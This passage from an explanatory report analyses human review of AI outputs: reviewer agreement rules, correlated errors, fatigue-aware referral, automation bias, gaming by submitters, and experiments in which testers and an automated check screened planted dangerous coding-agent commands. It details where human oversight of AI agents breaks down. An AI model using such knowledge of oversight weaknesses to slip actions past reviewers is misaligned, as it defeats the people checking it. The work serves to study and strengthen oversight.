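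### Combining two or three readings

An organisation can have more than one person read each case and use a rule to combine their verdicts. The simplest rules stop a case if either reader objects, or only if both do. Under arbitration, a third reader decides the cases on which the first two split. For harmful cases, this gives a catch rate of

0.8² + (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.896.

The table assumes that all readers are equally good, make independent mistakes and take 3 minutes per reading.

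| Rule | Harmful cases stopped | Harmless cases stopped | Readings | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 360 (80%) | 155 (10%) | 2,000 | 100 |
| Stop if either objects | 432 (96%) | 295 (19%) | 3,485 | 174 |
| Stop only if both object | 288 (64%) | 16 (1%) | 2,515 | 126 |
| Third reader for split cases | 403 (89.6%) | 43 (2.8%) | 4,423 | 221 |

The two simple rules need fewer than 4,000 readings because the first reader's verdict sometimes settles the case. For example, if one objection is enough to stop a case, nobody needs to reread a case that the first reader has stopped. Each rule reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Arbitration reduces both, and it gives the same result as a majority vote of three people while needing about a quarter fewer readings.

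The best rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Stopping a case whenever either reader objects catches 29 more harmful cases than arbitration does, but wrongly stops 251 more harmless ones. If reader time doesn't matter, that is worthwhile only when missing a harmful case is at least nine times as bad as stopping a harmless one. This might be true of irreversible payments but probably isn't true of borderline social media posts.

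Arbitration would need 221 hours of reader time a day, but the example team supplies only 120, so the backlog would grow without limit. Keeping utilisation at 83% would take about 44 reviewers instead of 20. If the existing team worked faster to keep up, each reading could last at most 98 seconds. If that lowered each reader's catch rate from 80% to 71%, arbitration would catch no more harmful cases than one careful reader. Split cases also have to wait for a third reader, which adds to the harm done before a decision.

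Arbitration could still be worthwhile for a sample of cases used to train or test the AI. When one reader decides, 155 of the 515 stopped cases are harmless, so 30% of the "harmful" labels are wrong. Arbitration reduces this to about 10%. Using it for 200 cases a day would take another 12 hours. That fits within the team's capacity but raises utilisation to 93%, which increases the congestion factor from 5 to 14. The organisation would do better to schedule these extra readings for quiet hours.

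### When readers make the same mistakes

All of these gains shrink if reviewers tend to miss the same cases. Suppose that submitters have disguised 45 of the 450 harmful cases so well that every reviewer passes them, and that each reviewer catches 360 of the other 405. Each reviewer still catches 80% of all harmful cases, but stopping a case when either reviewer objects now catches 400 instead of 432, and arbitration catches 391 instead of 403. The two reviewers also disagree less often, so kappa rises from 0.45 to 0.53. A manager who used kappa to measure quality would wrongly conclude that the team had improved.

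In larger panels, correlated errors can make it far more likely that every adviser is wrong. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) describes simulated panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong on about 5 items in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.5, all 14 are wrong on about 1.5% of items in the simulation. Fewer panels split as well, so people have less disagreement to alert them to a possible error.

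Readers may make the same mistakes simply because they have seen the same AI advice. The 45 missed cases could equally be ones where the AI gave a reassuring but wrong explanation. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they used AI, but the rise could come from better readings or from shared errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings made inexperienced readers much less likely to rate a scan as normal, so a second inexperienced reader with the same advice would be a poor check on the first.

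Whether AI assistance makes people's errors more alike seems to depend on when they receive it, at least for beginners. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. AI help during training improved accuracy but led to more shared errors than AI help during the diagnostic task. In the second experiment, novices who had used AI earlier in the task later made fewer shared errors when working without it.

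Organisations can't identify shared misses just from how often readers agree. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) explains how to estimate a minimum number of them from cases with known answers. The method multiplies the number of harmful cases that only the first reader caught by the number that only the second caught, then divides by the number that both caught. With independent readers, this gives 72 × 72 / 288 = 18, which is the number both missed. With the 45 disguised cases, it gives 40 × 40 / 320 = 5, but both missed 50. To find the rest, someone with better information than the original readers had must audit a sample of the cases that nobody stopped.

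Collecting the human verdict before anyone sees the AI's can keep their errors independent. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) test a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately, and a second person decides the case when they disagree. Using existing data from ten sets of tasks, including skin cancer diagnosis and spotting fake videos, they compared this procedure with showing people the AI's advice. The independent procedure was more accurate on all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases. At those rates, the example team would need 122 to 149 hours a day, slightly more than it has but far less than arbitration between people takes.

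When the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 percentage points worse than ordinary advice. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker sided with the person only 47% of the time. Cases that mislead an AI are apparently often hard for people too, so even separate judgements are not fully independent. The overall gain depended on the AI being right 77% of the time, and an organisation with a less accurate AI could lose accuracy by adopting the procedure.

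### Scoring an AI against a contested label

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that scoring an AI against a majority label is a poor measure of its skill when experts disagree. If three out of five doctors see a disease on a scan, another doctor with similar training has about a 60% chance of matching the majority, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On 100 such scans, the doctor would almost never score 80% or more. If nine out of ten doctors agreed on each scan, the same doctor would score at least 80% about 99% of the time.

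Elangovan and colleagues studied 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists matched the majority 95% of the time when the five were unanimous, but only 63% when they had split three to two. The contested cases also made weaknesses in the AI models harder to see. Radiologists and models were scored on spotting medical devices such as tubes, using a scale that combines missed findings and false alarms. On unanimous cases, radiologists scored 0.98 and two leading models scored more than 0.22 lower. On split cases, radiologists scored 0.72 and the models averaged 0.76. The models would therefore have ranked above the radiologists on a test made up mostly of contested cases.

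Appointing a senior person to settle each disagreement does not solve the problem, because another senior person might have chosen the other label. Elangovan and colleagues treat that person's verdict as one more opinion. They recommend reporting results separately for cases with high and low agreement. A poor score on the high-agreement cases is good evidence of a fault in the AI, unless the experts share a mistake. Separating the cases this way requires several readings of each one. If 60% of all reviewers would stop a post, three reviewers chosen at random will still be unanimous 28% of the time, so some contested cases will look clear.

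### Whether to keep or reduce disagreement

Researchers who want to preserve disagreement argue that a majority label discards information. If six in ten reviewers would stop a post, a majority label records it as harmful, just as it would if all ten would stop it. A soft label records the 60%. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes tests that score a model on how closely it predicts the split in opinion. One measure adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares. For this post, a model that predicts a 60–40 split has an error of 0, while one that predicts that every reviewer would stop it has an error of 0.8 (0.4 for each answer). The paper also notes that people's beliefs and identities affect what they find offensive. Majority labels can therefore consistently hide a minority's view, even if the few people who object to a slur are the ones who understand it.

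Soft labels could also improve referral, because an AI that predicts disagreement on a case could send it to two readers while sending clear cases to one. But soft labels need many readings to be accurate. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) warns that estimates of uncertainty from only a few labels are biased. Soft labels also preserve readers' mistakes along with their real differences of opinion.

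One reason to reduce disagreement is that each submitter receives a single decision. A platform cannot remove 60% of a post, and two people with the same claim should not get different answers because they were assigned different reviewers. Reducing disagreement can also improve accuracy. Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that the average squared error of a set of judgements equals the square of their bias plus the square of their noise. If reviewers value a £1,000 claim £300 too high on average, with a standard deviation of £400, the typical error is £500. It would fall to £400 without the bias and to £300 without the noise.

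Kahneman recommends a noise audit, in which an organisation gives the same realistic cases to interchangeable staff and measures how much their answers vary. The organisation doesn't need to know the right answers. At one insurer, executives expected about 10% variation between underwriters, but the actual figure was 55%. A noise audit will not detect a bias that all the staff share.

Guidelines and checklists can make reviewers more consistent, but can also introduce a shared bias by drawing everyone's attention away from the same things. According to Liu and colleagues, a checklist helps only if it reduces the variance of the reviewers' average score by more than the square of the bias it adds. Their checklist for conference papers cut the error of simulated three-person committees by 58% at one conference and 21% at another. They measured error against the average opinion of all eligible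 reviewers, so if that opinion is wrong, a more consistent committee will match it more closely. Replacing reviewers with an algorithm takes this tradeoff between consistency and bias further. Sunstein (2022) argues in *Governing by Algorithm?* that algorithms can counteract human biases but can also perpetuate discrimination in their data.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because an organisation can apply one rule to submitters and still record every reviewer's verdict. Slips and differences in strictness are worth reducing in almost any service. Contested cases are harder, because Kahneman defines noise as unwanted variability, and someone has to decide which variability is unwanted. He accepts, for example, that nobody wants all film reviewers to agree. If a platform writes a rule for posts that divide its reviewers, it will treat submitters more equally, but it will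 also have chosen one answer to a disputed question. The recorded verdicts will show how many reviewers would have chosen differently.

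## Models of reviewers and submitters who change their behaviour

The models so far hold behaviour fixed, except that some reviewers check less when the queue is long. In the invented example, the catch rate stays at 80% however many cases a reviewer has already checked that day, and submitters send the same 500 harmful cases however the AI treats them. Other models drop these assumptions. Most rest on simulations, so they are better at showing how a change could spread through a system than how large it would be.

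### Reviewers who tire or run out of hours

In learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, a system learns when to use the AI's answer and when to ask a person. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a reviewer's accuracy as a curve that changes with workload, whereas most of this research assumes accuracy is fixed. The simulated reviewers improve briefly as they warm up, then decline towards a minimum. In one version, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and then falls towards 70%. Each case referred to a reviewer moves them one step along the curve, and they return to the start overnight.

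A referral in the morning therefore leaves the reviewer slightly less reliable in the afternoon. The FALCON system accounts for this by basing each referral on both the case and the reviewer's workload so far. In a test on everyday images, its average accuracy across all referral rates was 0.8 percentage points higher than the best competing system's when reviewers hardly tired, 3.8 points higher when they tired at a normal rate and 5 points higher when they tired quickly.

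Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON only with simulated reviewers of colon tissue. They based the reviewers' decline in performance on real mammogram readings, where it fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. They also treat every case as equally tiring, which is doubtful when some take seconds and others half an hour.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) deals with a different limit, the number of cases each person can review in a day. In the paper's system, DeCCaF, a reviewer's accuracy varies from case to case but does not fall with workload. The system estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right on each case, then assigns a whole batch of cases at once.

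Suppose Ann is right on 95% of easy cases and 90% of hard ones, while Ben is right on 90% and 60%. Each has time for one more case. If an easy case arrives first and goes to Ann because she is better at it, Ben gets the hard case that follows, and together they get 1.55 cases right on average. Giving Ben the easy case and Ann the hard one raises this to 1.8.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on bank account fraud with teams of nine synthetic analysts. It cut the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average, though in one of six scenarios it did no better than random assignment. They also point out that the best analyst may get the hardest cases and then look worse in performance reviews. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would also help an organisation notice when a reviewer's accuracy changes.

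### When more review lets more harm through

Turan applies the idea of a tiring reviewer to the 125 coding-agent actions described earlier, of which 83 needed approval or blocking. An AI model gives the less clear-cut actions a risk score, and fixed rules score the rest. Referred actions go to one reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous action is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first 25 reviews, half of them after 50, and a fifth from 65 onwards. Turan then tries every threshold and counts the dangerous actions that get through, either because the AI never referred them or because the reviewer missed them.

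| Capacity (C) | Best referral rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, referring every action lets more danger through than referring about two-thirds of them, because safe actions take up early places in the stream, when the reviewer is fresh, and push dangerous ones to later places, when the reviewer is tired. The extra reviews are still useful. With C = 25, each of the 45 extra reviews has at least a 20% chance of catching a dangerous action.

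In this model, referring everything would do no extra harm if the reviewer could check the riskiest actions first. A moderation team can sort its queue this way, but a coding agent usually can't wait while someone sorts its actions, so the argument for referring less is stronger for agents than for posts that can wait a few hours.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data on real reviewers. The three reviewers who disagreed about these actions were language-model personas, and Turan alone decided which actions counted as dangerous. The finding that full referral is worse follows from the assumed curve, as Turan acknowledges. With a milder curve, in which reliability never fell below 70%, for instance, referring everything could well be the best policy. An organisation would need to measure its own reviewers' reliability before using the model to set a threshold.

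### Trust, alertness and skill

Changes in trust, alertness and skill can last much longer than tiredness.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks AI drafts and knows how often they contain an error. If there is an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average and fixing it takes R minutes. An error that escapes costs c minutes later on. If a share q of drafts contain an error, the best time to spend checking each one is

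κ × ln(q/q†) minutes, where q† = κ/(c − R).

When the AI's error rate is below q†, checking is not worth the time. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q† is 0.85%. The worker should check for about 12 minutes if the AI is wrong 10% of the time and about 4 minutes if it is wrong 2% of the time. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A more accurate AI saves the worker time, but the finished work does not improve until the AI's error rate falls below q†.

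A worker who trusts the AI too much works faster but lets through more errors. One who believes the AI's error rate is a tenth of what it really is, but still checks some of its work, lets through ten times as many errors. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer rather than on people. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

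A simple extension of Lijo's model explains where the wrong belief comes from. Suppose the worker estimates the error rate from the errors they have caught. The estimate will be too low because it leaves out the errors they missed. They then check for less time, catch fewer errors and lower the estimate again. If the true error rate is 10%, the estimate settles at about 9%, which does little harm. If the true rate is 3%, the estimate keeps falling until the worker stops checking. Checking time drops from 6.3 minutes to zero after seven revisions, and the share of drafts that go out with an error rises from 0.85% to 3%. Telling the worker about the errors they missed would break this feedback loop.

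A run of correct outputs is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. With 95% confidence, thirty in a row rule out only error rates above about 10%. Lijo calculates that, in the example, it would take 352 in a row to justify no longer checking. Users may relax much sooner. In the user study in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), they did so within a single session.

Reviewers can become less alert even when their trust in the AI hasn't increased. They may know that it makes mistakes and still miss one after hundreds of harmless cases. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who seldom need to intervene become passive and lose track of what the system is doing. A more accurate AI makes this worse because there are fewer errors to keep reviewers alert. Planting known errors measures reviewers' catch rate and also gives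 them more errors to find.

Loss of skill is slower and harder to reverse. A reviewer who only approves or rejects the AI's work gets less practice at doing that work, and a newcomer may never learn it. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and does not estimate how fast skill declines.

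Reviewers may also check less simply because it suits them. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model workers who judge the AI correctly but bear the effort of checking themselves, while the organisation bears much of the cost of failure. In an example based on their figures, a worker who does a task by hand succeeds 75% of the time. The worker gains 8 from a success, loses 6 from a failure and spends effort worth 2.5, so the average payoff is 2:

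0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.

Accepting the AI's answer unchecked takes no effort, and the payoff is 1.98 if the AI is right 57% of the time and 2.12 if it is right 58% of the time. A worker who is poor at spotting errors gains little from checking, so they will switch to accepting the AI's answers unchecked when its accuracy rises from 57% to 58%. Their success rate then falls from 75% to 58%. A worker who is good at spotting errors would check the AI's answers instead, and could end up above 75%. Two reviewers with similar records before the AI was introduced may therefore perform very differently afterwards.

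### Submitters who learn what the system rewards

Strategic classification is the study of situations in which people change the attributes a system measures whenever they gain more than they lose by doing so. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in the family's home, because that number correlates with success at school. Parents who find out can fill an attic with unread books to improve their child's chance of admission.

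Suppose that pupils from homes with at least 100 books do well and all others do badly. On past data, an admissions cutoff of 100 books makes no mistakes. But if a book costs £5 and parents will spend up to £200 to win a place, every family with 60 or more books will now show at least 100. The cutoff is then no longer accurate, because the past data don't describe the families who now apply.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general account of systems whose use changes the data they have to predict. Sometimes the outcome itself changes. If a bank charges an applicant a higher interest rate because it thinks they are likely to default, the extra cost makes default more likely.

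The school could anticipate that parents will buy books and raise its cutoff to 140. Only families who started with at least 100 books would find it worth buying enough to qualify, so the school would again make no mistakes. But families with between 100 and 139 books would have to buy more to win places that their children deserved anyway. To choose that cutoff, the school would also need to know roughly how much parents are willing to spend.

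A more common response is to keep retraining on new data. At a cutoff of 100, the school finds that most pupils whose families show exactly 100 books do badly, so it raises the cutoff to 101, and parents buy one more book. If families are spread evenly across the range, this continues until the cutoff reaches 120. By then, just over half of the pupils at the cutoff do well, so the school sees no reason in its data to raise it again. But it still admits children from homes that started with 80 to 99 books, whom a cutoff of 140 would have kept out.

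Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. The school example shows that a stable model may not be the best one. Their results require, among other conditions, that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Otherwise, retraining may never reach a stable model. In their simulation of loan applicants, retraining reached one within a few rounds when applications were hard to change, but failed to when they were easy to change. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to a broad class of learning methods that reach stability however the data change in response to the model.

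Keeping the rule secret offers limited protection. Hardt and colleagues note that details can leak and that outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that applicants who can't see the rule will still try to improve their chances, for example by opening or closing credit cards to raise their credit scores.

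### Improvement, disguise and volume

Some changes by submitters are real improvements, while others only make an application look better. Parents who read more with their children may help them do better at school, but having more books that nobody reads does not. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) distinguishes the two kinds of change by whether the changed feature causes the outcome. In insurance, a claimant who learns to attach a missing receipt makes the claim easier to verify, but one who learns which words avoid a query only hides what a reviewer might have questioned.

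Models of strategic behaviour often leave out the possibility that people really improve. In the loan simulation, for example, applicants change their features but never their chance of repaying. An organisation that treats every change as manipulation may raise its requirements for people who have made the improvements it wanted.

Submitters can also resend stopped cases without improving or disguising them. In the invented example, a harmful case has a 28% chance of getting through on each attempt. If submitters resend each stopped case up to twice, and the attempts are independent, 63% of harmful cases eventually get through. Harmful submissions rise from 500 to about 1,120 a day, and total referrals from 2,000 to about 2,560. The team can review only 2,400 a day, so resubmission alone would overload it.

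Academic publishing has a similar problem. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that NeurIPS received 30,709 papers in 2026, more than three times as many as in 2021, and that reviewing them took about 184,000 hours. The total does not show how much of the growth came from resubmissions. *Science Utopia?* (2026) uses a simulation to separate the effect of resubmissions from that of new researchers. New researchers brought more papers but also more reviewers, so the load on each reviewer hardly changed. Resubmissions brought no new reviewers. Together, the two added more submissions than the sum of their separate effects, presumably because each new paper could be resubmitted several times.

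A heavier load can then encourage more submissions. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) assumes that reviewers' errors grow with their workload, based on data from ICLR, another machine-learning conference. If reviews become less reliable, a weak paper has a better chance of acceptance and its authors have more reason to submit it. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) also models a feedback loop, which arises because authors choose where to submit and journals cannot attract more reviewers by paying them.

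### Combining the changes

Suppose that all of this happens in the invented example. Submitters disguise their cases, so the AI refers 80% of the harmful ones instead of 90%. The queue grows, and 10% of referrals expire before anyone reviews them. Reviewers become less careful, and their catch rate falls from 80% to 60%. If expired cases go through, the share of harm stopped is

share referred × share reviewed in time × catch rate = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.432.

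The system now stops 43% of harmful cases, compared with 72% before.

| Change | Referred | Reviewed in time | Stopped | Share of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 450 | 360 | 72% |
| AI refers 80% | 400 | 400 | 320 | 64% |
| 10% of referrals expire | 450 | 405 | 324 | 65% |
| Catch rate falls to 60% | 450 | 450 | 270 | 54% |
| All three | 400 | 360 | 216 | 43% |

The fall in the catch rate has the largest effect. On its own, it lets through 90 more harmful cases a day, compared with 40 for the AI's missed referrals and 36 for expired cases. Reversing it would also help most. If the organisation restored only the catch rate, to 80%, it would stop a total of 288 harmful cases a day, compared with 243 if it fixed only the AI and 240 if it fixed only the queue. But this ranking depends on the sizes chosen for the example, in which the catch rate fell by a quarter and the other two shares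 fell by about a tenth. Because the formula multiplies the three shares, an equal proportional fall in any of them would let through the same number of additional harmful cases.

The calculation treats the changes as separate, but each can cause another. Once the system stops only 43% of harmful cases, a submitter who makes three independent attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one through, up from 63%. That gives submitters more reason to resend cases, which lengthens the queue. More cases then expire, and reviewers have less time for each one.

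Careless reviews can also put more wrong labels into the AI's training data. Reviewers who catch 80% of the harmful cases they see approve the other 20%, and those who catch 60% approve 40%. An AI retrained on those labels may refer fewer harmful cases to reviewers. Seeing fewer of these cases gives reviewers more reason to trust the AI and less to keep them alert.

Some effects work in the opposite direction. Faster, less careful reviews shorten the queue, so fewer cases expire. Referring fewer cases also gives reviewers more time, which is the argument for FALCON and for Turan's lower referral rate. The benefit depends on how much the catch rate recovers. If the AI refers 90% of harmful cases and reviewers catch 60% of those, cutting the referred share to 80% stops more harm only if the catch rate rises above 67.5%. If reviewers already catch 80%, the rate would have to rise above 90%.

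## Laboratory experiments on load, repetition and faulty advice

In the models, reviewers hurry when the queue is long, tire as the day goes on and come to trust a reliable AI too much. Experimenters can test these assumptions by changing one condition at a time and giving people cases with known answers.

### Load

Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, put people in charge of a queue of simulated customers who each wanted a joke. The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* reports roughly 400 participants. For each customer, participants saw ratings of four jokes and picked one of eight others. One group could click a button to see a good algorithm's choice, a second could do the same with a poor algorithm, and a third had no algorithm. Participants earned more if the customer liked the joke and if the customer got it quickly, counting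 time spent in line.

Customers arrived slowly for some participants and quickly for others. In the fast version, Snyder and colleagues sent an average of 7.5 customers a minute for five rounds of five minutes. A participant had to finish with each customer in 8 seconds to keep up. Someone who took 10 seconds would have seven or eight people waiting by the end of a round.

People followed the algorithm more when it was good and also when customers arrived quickly. Compared with people who had no algorithm, those with the good one recommended better jokes and those with the poor one recommended slightly worse jokes. Customers got through faster with an algorithm than without one only when the algorithm was good and arrivals were fast, although every participant would have earned more by working faster.

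Advice saves little time if people still work out their own answer before accepting it. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes "learning by using", in which workers judge an algorithm's quality from repeated use. Participants who had the good algorithm and faced fast arrivals increasingly took its choice by default and worked especially quickly in the later rounds.

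The direction of this result matches Bartolucci and Vivo's model, which predicts that busy reviewers check less. It also suggests a danger, because a long queue is no evidence that the advice is right. For staffing, the result supports the caution about Xiao's doctors. An organisation that gives reviewers AI advice and plans for faster reviews may not get them, particularly in quiet periods or while reviewers are still deciding whether to trust the system. The experiment can't be used to estimate a catch rate, though, because a bad joke cost the participant only a few cents and nothing in the task resembled a dangerous case that someone could miss.

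AI may also shorten a queue by making review times more even. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), the standard deviation of radiologists' reporting speed was 64% of its mean without AI support and 50% with it. If review times vary as much as reporting speed did, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives an 11% shorter average wait with AI support at the same utilisation.

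### Repetition

Anthropic's research vendor showed a dangerous command to 1,053 testers, and 13.6% of them stopped it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were professionals doing coding tasks in an environment that existed only for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through the session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with the dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

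Each tester saw only one such command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than the same people over time. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to show the command. If it appeared after a set amount of time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would include more people who click through quickly, and the comparison would exaggerate the effect of repetition.

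Even taken at face value, the effect of repetition accounts for little of the failure. If every tester had done as well as the early ones, they would have caught 17% overall instead of 13.6%. Even early in a session, these testers did worse than Turan's simulated reviewer at its most tired, which still caught 20%. Other possible explanations are that the testers had nothing to lose and that they brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work.

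Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated check that has since replaced most of its prompts, and the check blocked 89% of them. Anthropic's published counts can be used to calculate how often the check and the tester both failed on the same command.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
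| All | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, the cases where a second reader would have been most useful. Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in this result. It published the figures alongside a claim that business customers who use the check complete about 25% more code changes. The comparison also lacks a false-alarm rate for either side. Without one, a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, even though users would soon have switched it off.

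Because each tester was given only one planted command, the 13.6% rate could mean that about one tester in seven reads every prompt carefully and would catch almost anything, or that all of them glance at prompts and happen to notice about one danger in seven. An organisation should look for careful reviewers in the first case and change the task in the second. Planting several commands per tester would distinguish the two, although testers who spotted one would probably be more alert afterwards.

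Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is a situation the experiment did not cover.

### Advice that gets worse

Another kind of failure occurs when an AI that used to give good advice stops doing so. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study of this, published in npj Digital Medicine, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. The AI was right 90% of the time at first, then 60%, then 50% and finally never. In the last stage, the researchers also mismatched the audio and visual cues.

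The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, while 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

Requiring one group of physicians to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer did not improve performance. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is often proposed to reduce automation bias, since people who have committed to an answer should be harder to sway. In the last stage, the physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 48 physicians split between two groups, some of that gap could be chance, but the result does not support the idea that an independent first judgment is enough.

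Berger and colleagues' procedure had the same weakness when the AI was wrong, even though it brings in a second person to settle disagreements. The physicians, by contrast, had to choose between the AI's answer and their own. An organisation that adopts either procedure should test it on cases where the AI is wrong, because a good average result can hide this weakness.

The physicians rejected bad advice more often than they reported it. In the last stage every AI answer was wrong, so every correct answer was an override, and the physicians must have overridden the AI on at least 58% of cases. In the first stage the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians 81%, so they must have agreed on at least 71% of cases, which leaves at most 29% as overrides. The override rate therefore at least doubled, although most of the physicians never reported a change.

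Someone watching that rate across a whole team would have noticed. According to Neely, the researchers favour monitoring by the organisation, which can look for patterns across thousands of decisions. A fault confined to one type of case would be harder to find this way because it would barely change the overall rate.

The study tested only one diagnostic skill, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and few systems in service go from 90% to zero. The mismatched cues may have made the last stage harder even without an AI, so the faulty advice may not account for the whole fall in accuracy. The researchers call their findings initial evidence.

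### Who gains from AI advice

An AI that is usually right can still mislead. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists did this with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the average opinion of five chest specialists.

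By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. But showing them its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average, and it slowed them down by 4%. Clinical history did improve their diagnoses, which suggests that they knew how to use new information when it came in a familiar form.

The radiologists did take the AI into account, moving their own estimates 18% closer to its predictions. Their diagnoses improved when the AI was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its predictions as independent of their own judgment even though both were based largely on the same image.

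Suppose half of all patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and puts the probability at 70%, and so does the AI. If both estimates are based on the same shadow, the probability is still 70%. A radiologist who counts the two estimates as separate pieces of evidence will arrive at 84%.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can unlearn these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its estimate. This contradicts the usual practice of showing the AI's output to the person who decides. However, the AI in the experiment dates from 2019 and gave a probability with no explanation. A more accurate system would change how many cases are worth delegating to it, and radiologists might find it easier to judge the estimates of a system that marked the suspicious area.

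Individual radiologists also differed widely from the average. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 of the radiologists on 15 diagnostic tasks. Error was the gap, in percentage points, between a radiologist's estimate and the specialists'. After a correction for chance variation, AI reduced error by 0.47 points for the half of radiologists who gained most and increased it by 0.36 points for the other half. Without AI, radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

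Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI tools before did not predict which half a radiologist belonged to. Accuracy without AI was not a statistically significant predictor either when Yu and colleagues measured accuracy and improvement on separate cases. When they used the same cases for both, weaker readers seemed to gain more from AI. Such a pattern can appear even if AI makes no difference, because a radiologist who happens to read a case badly will probably do better on the second attempt, with or without help.

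The size of the AI's mistake mattered more. When its estimate was within 20 points of the specialists', as it was in the great majority of readings, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points. When the AI's estimate was more than 80 points out, their error rose by 17 points. Mistakes that large were rare, but each one undid the benefit of about 25 good estimates. An organisation choosing between two models should therefore look at their worst mistakes as well as their average accuracy.

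Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the experiment with all 227 radiologists and a different measure, the share of yes-or-no diagnoses that matched the specialists'. AI raised this share from 90.1% to 90.6%. Martin also looked at calibration, or how closely a person's average confidence matches their accuracy. If two radiologists are both right 90% of the time, one who feels 99% sure sees less reason to listen when the AI disagrees than one who feels 90% sure.

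Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained on average 0.49 percentage points more from AI. Radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate than others with similar calibration gained 0.69 points less.

These associations are too small to use in deciding who should see the AI's advice. The change in accuracy on a single patient had a standard deviation of 9.4 points, about twenty times the effect of calibration. The calibration result is also not statistically significant among the 159 radiologists in the largest of the three designs, or with two alternative measures of calibration. Martin co-wrote the earlier paper that proposed the theory.

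All three analyses draw on the same experiment, so their agreement does not count as replication. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring each radiologist's response directly, on cases like those they will see at work. This is expensive, but it avoids guessing their response from a CV.

### Advice that people can check

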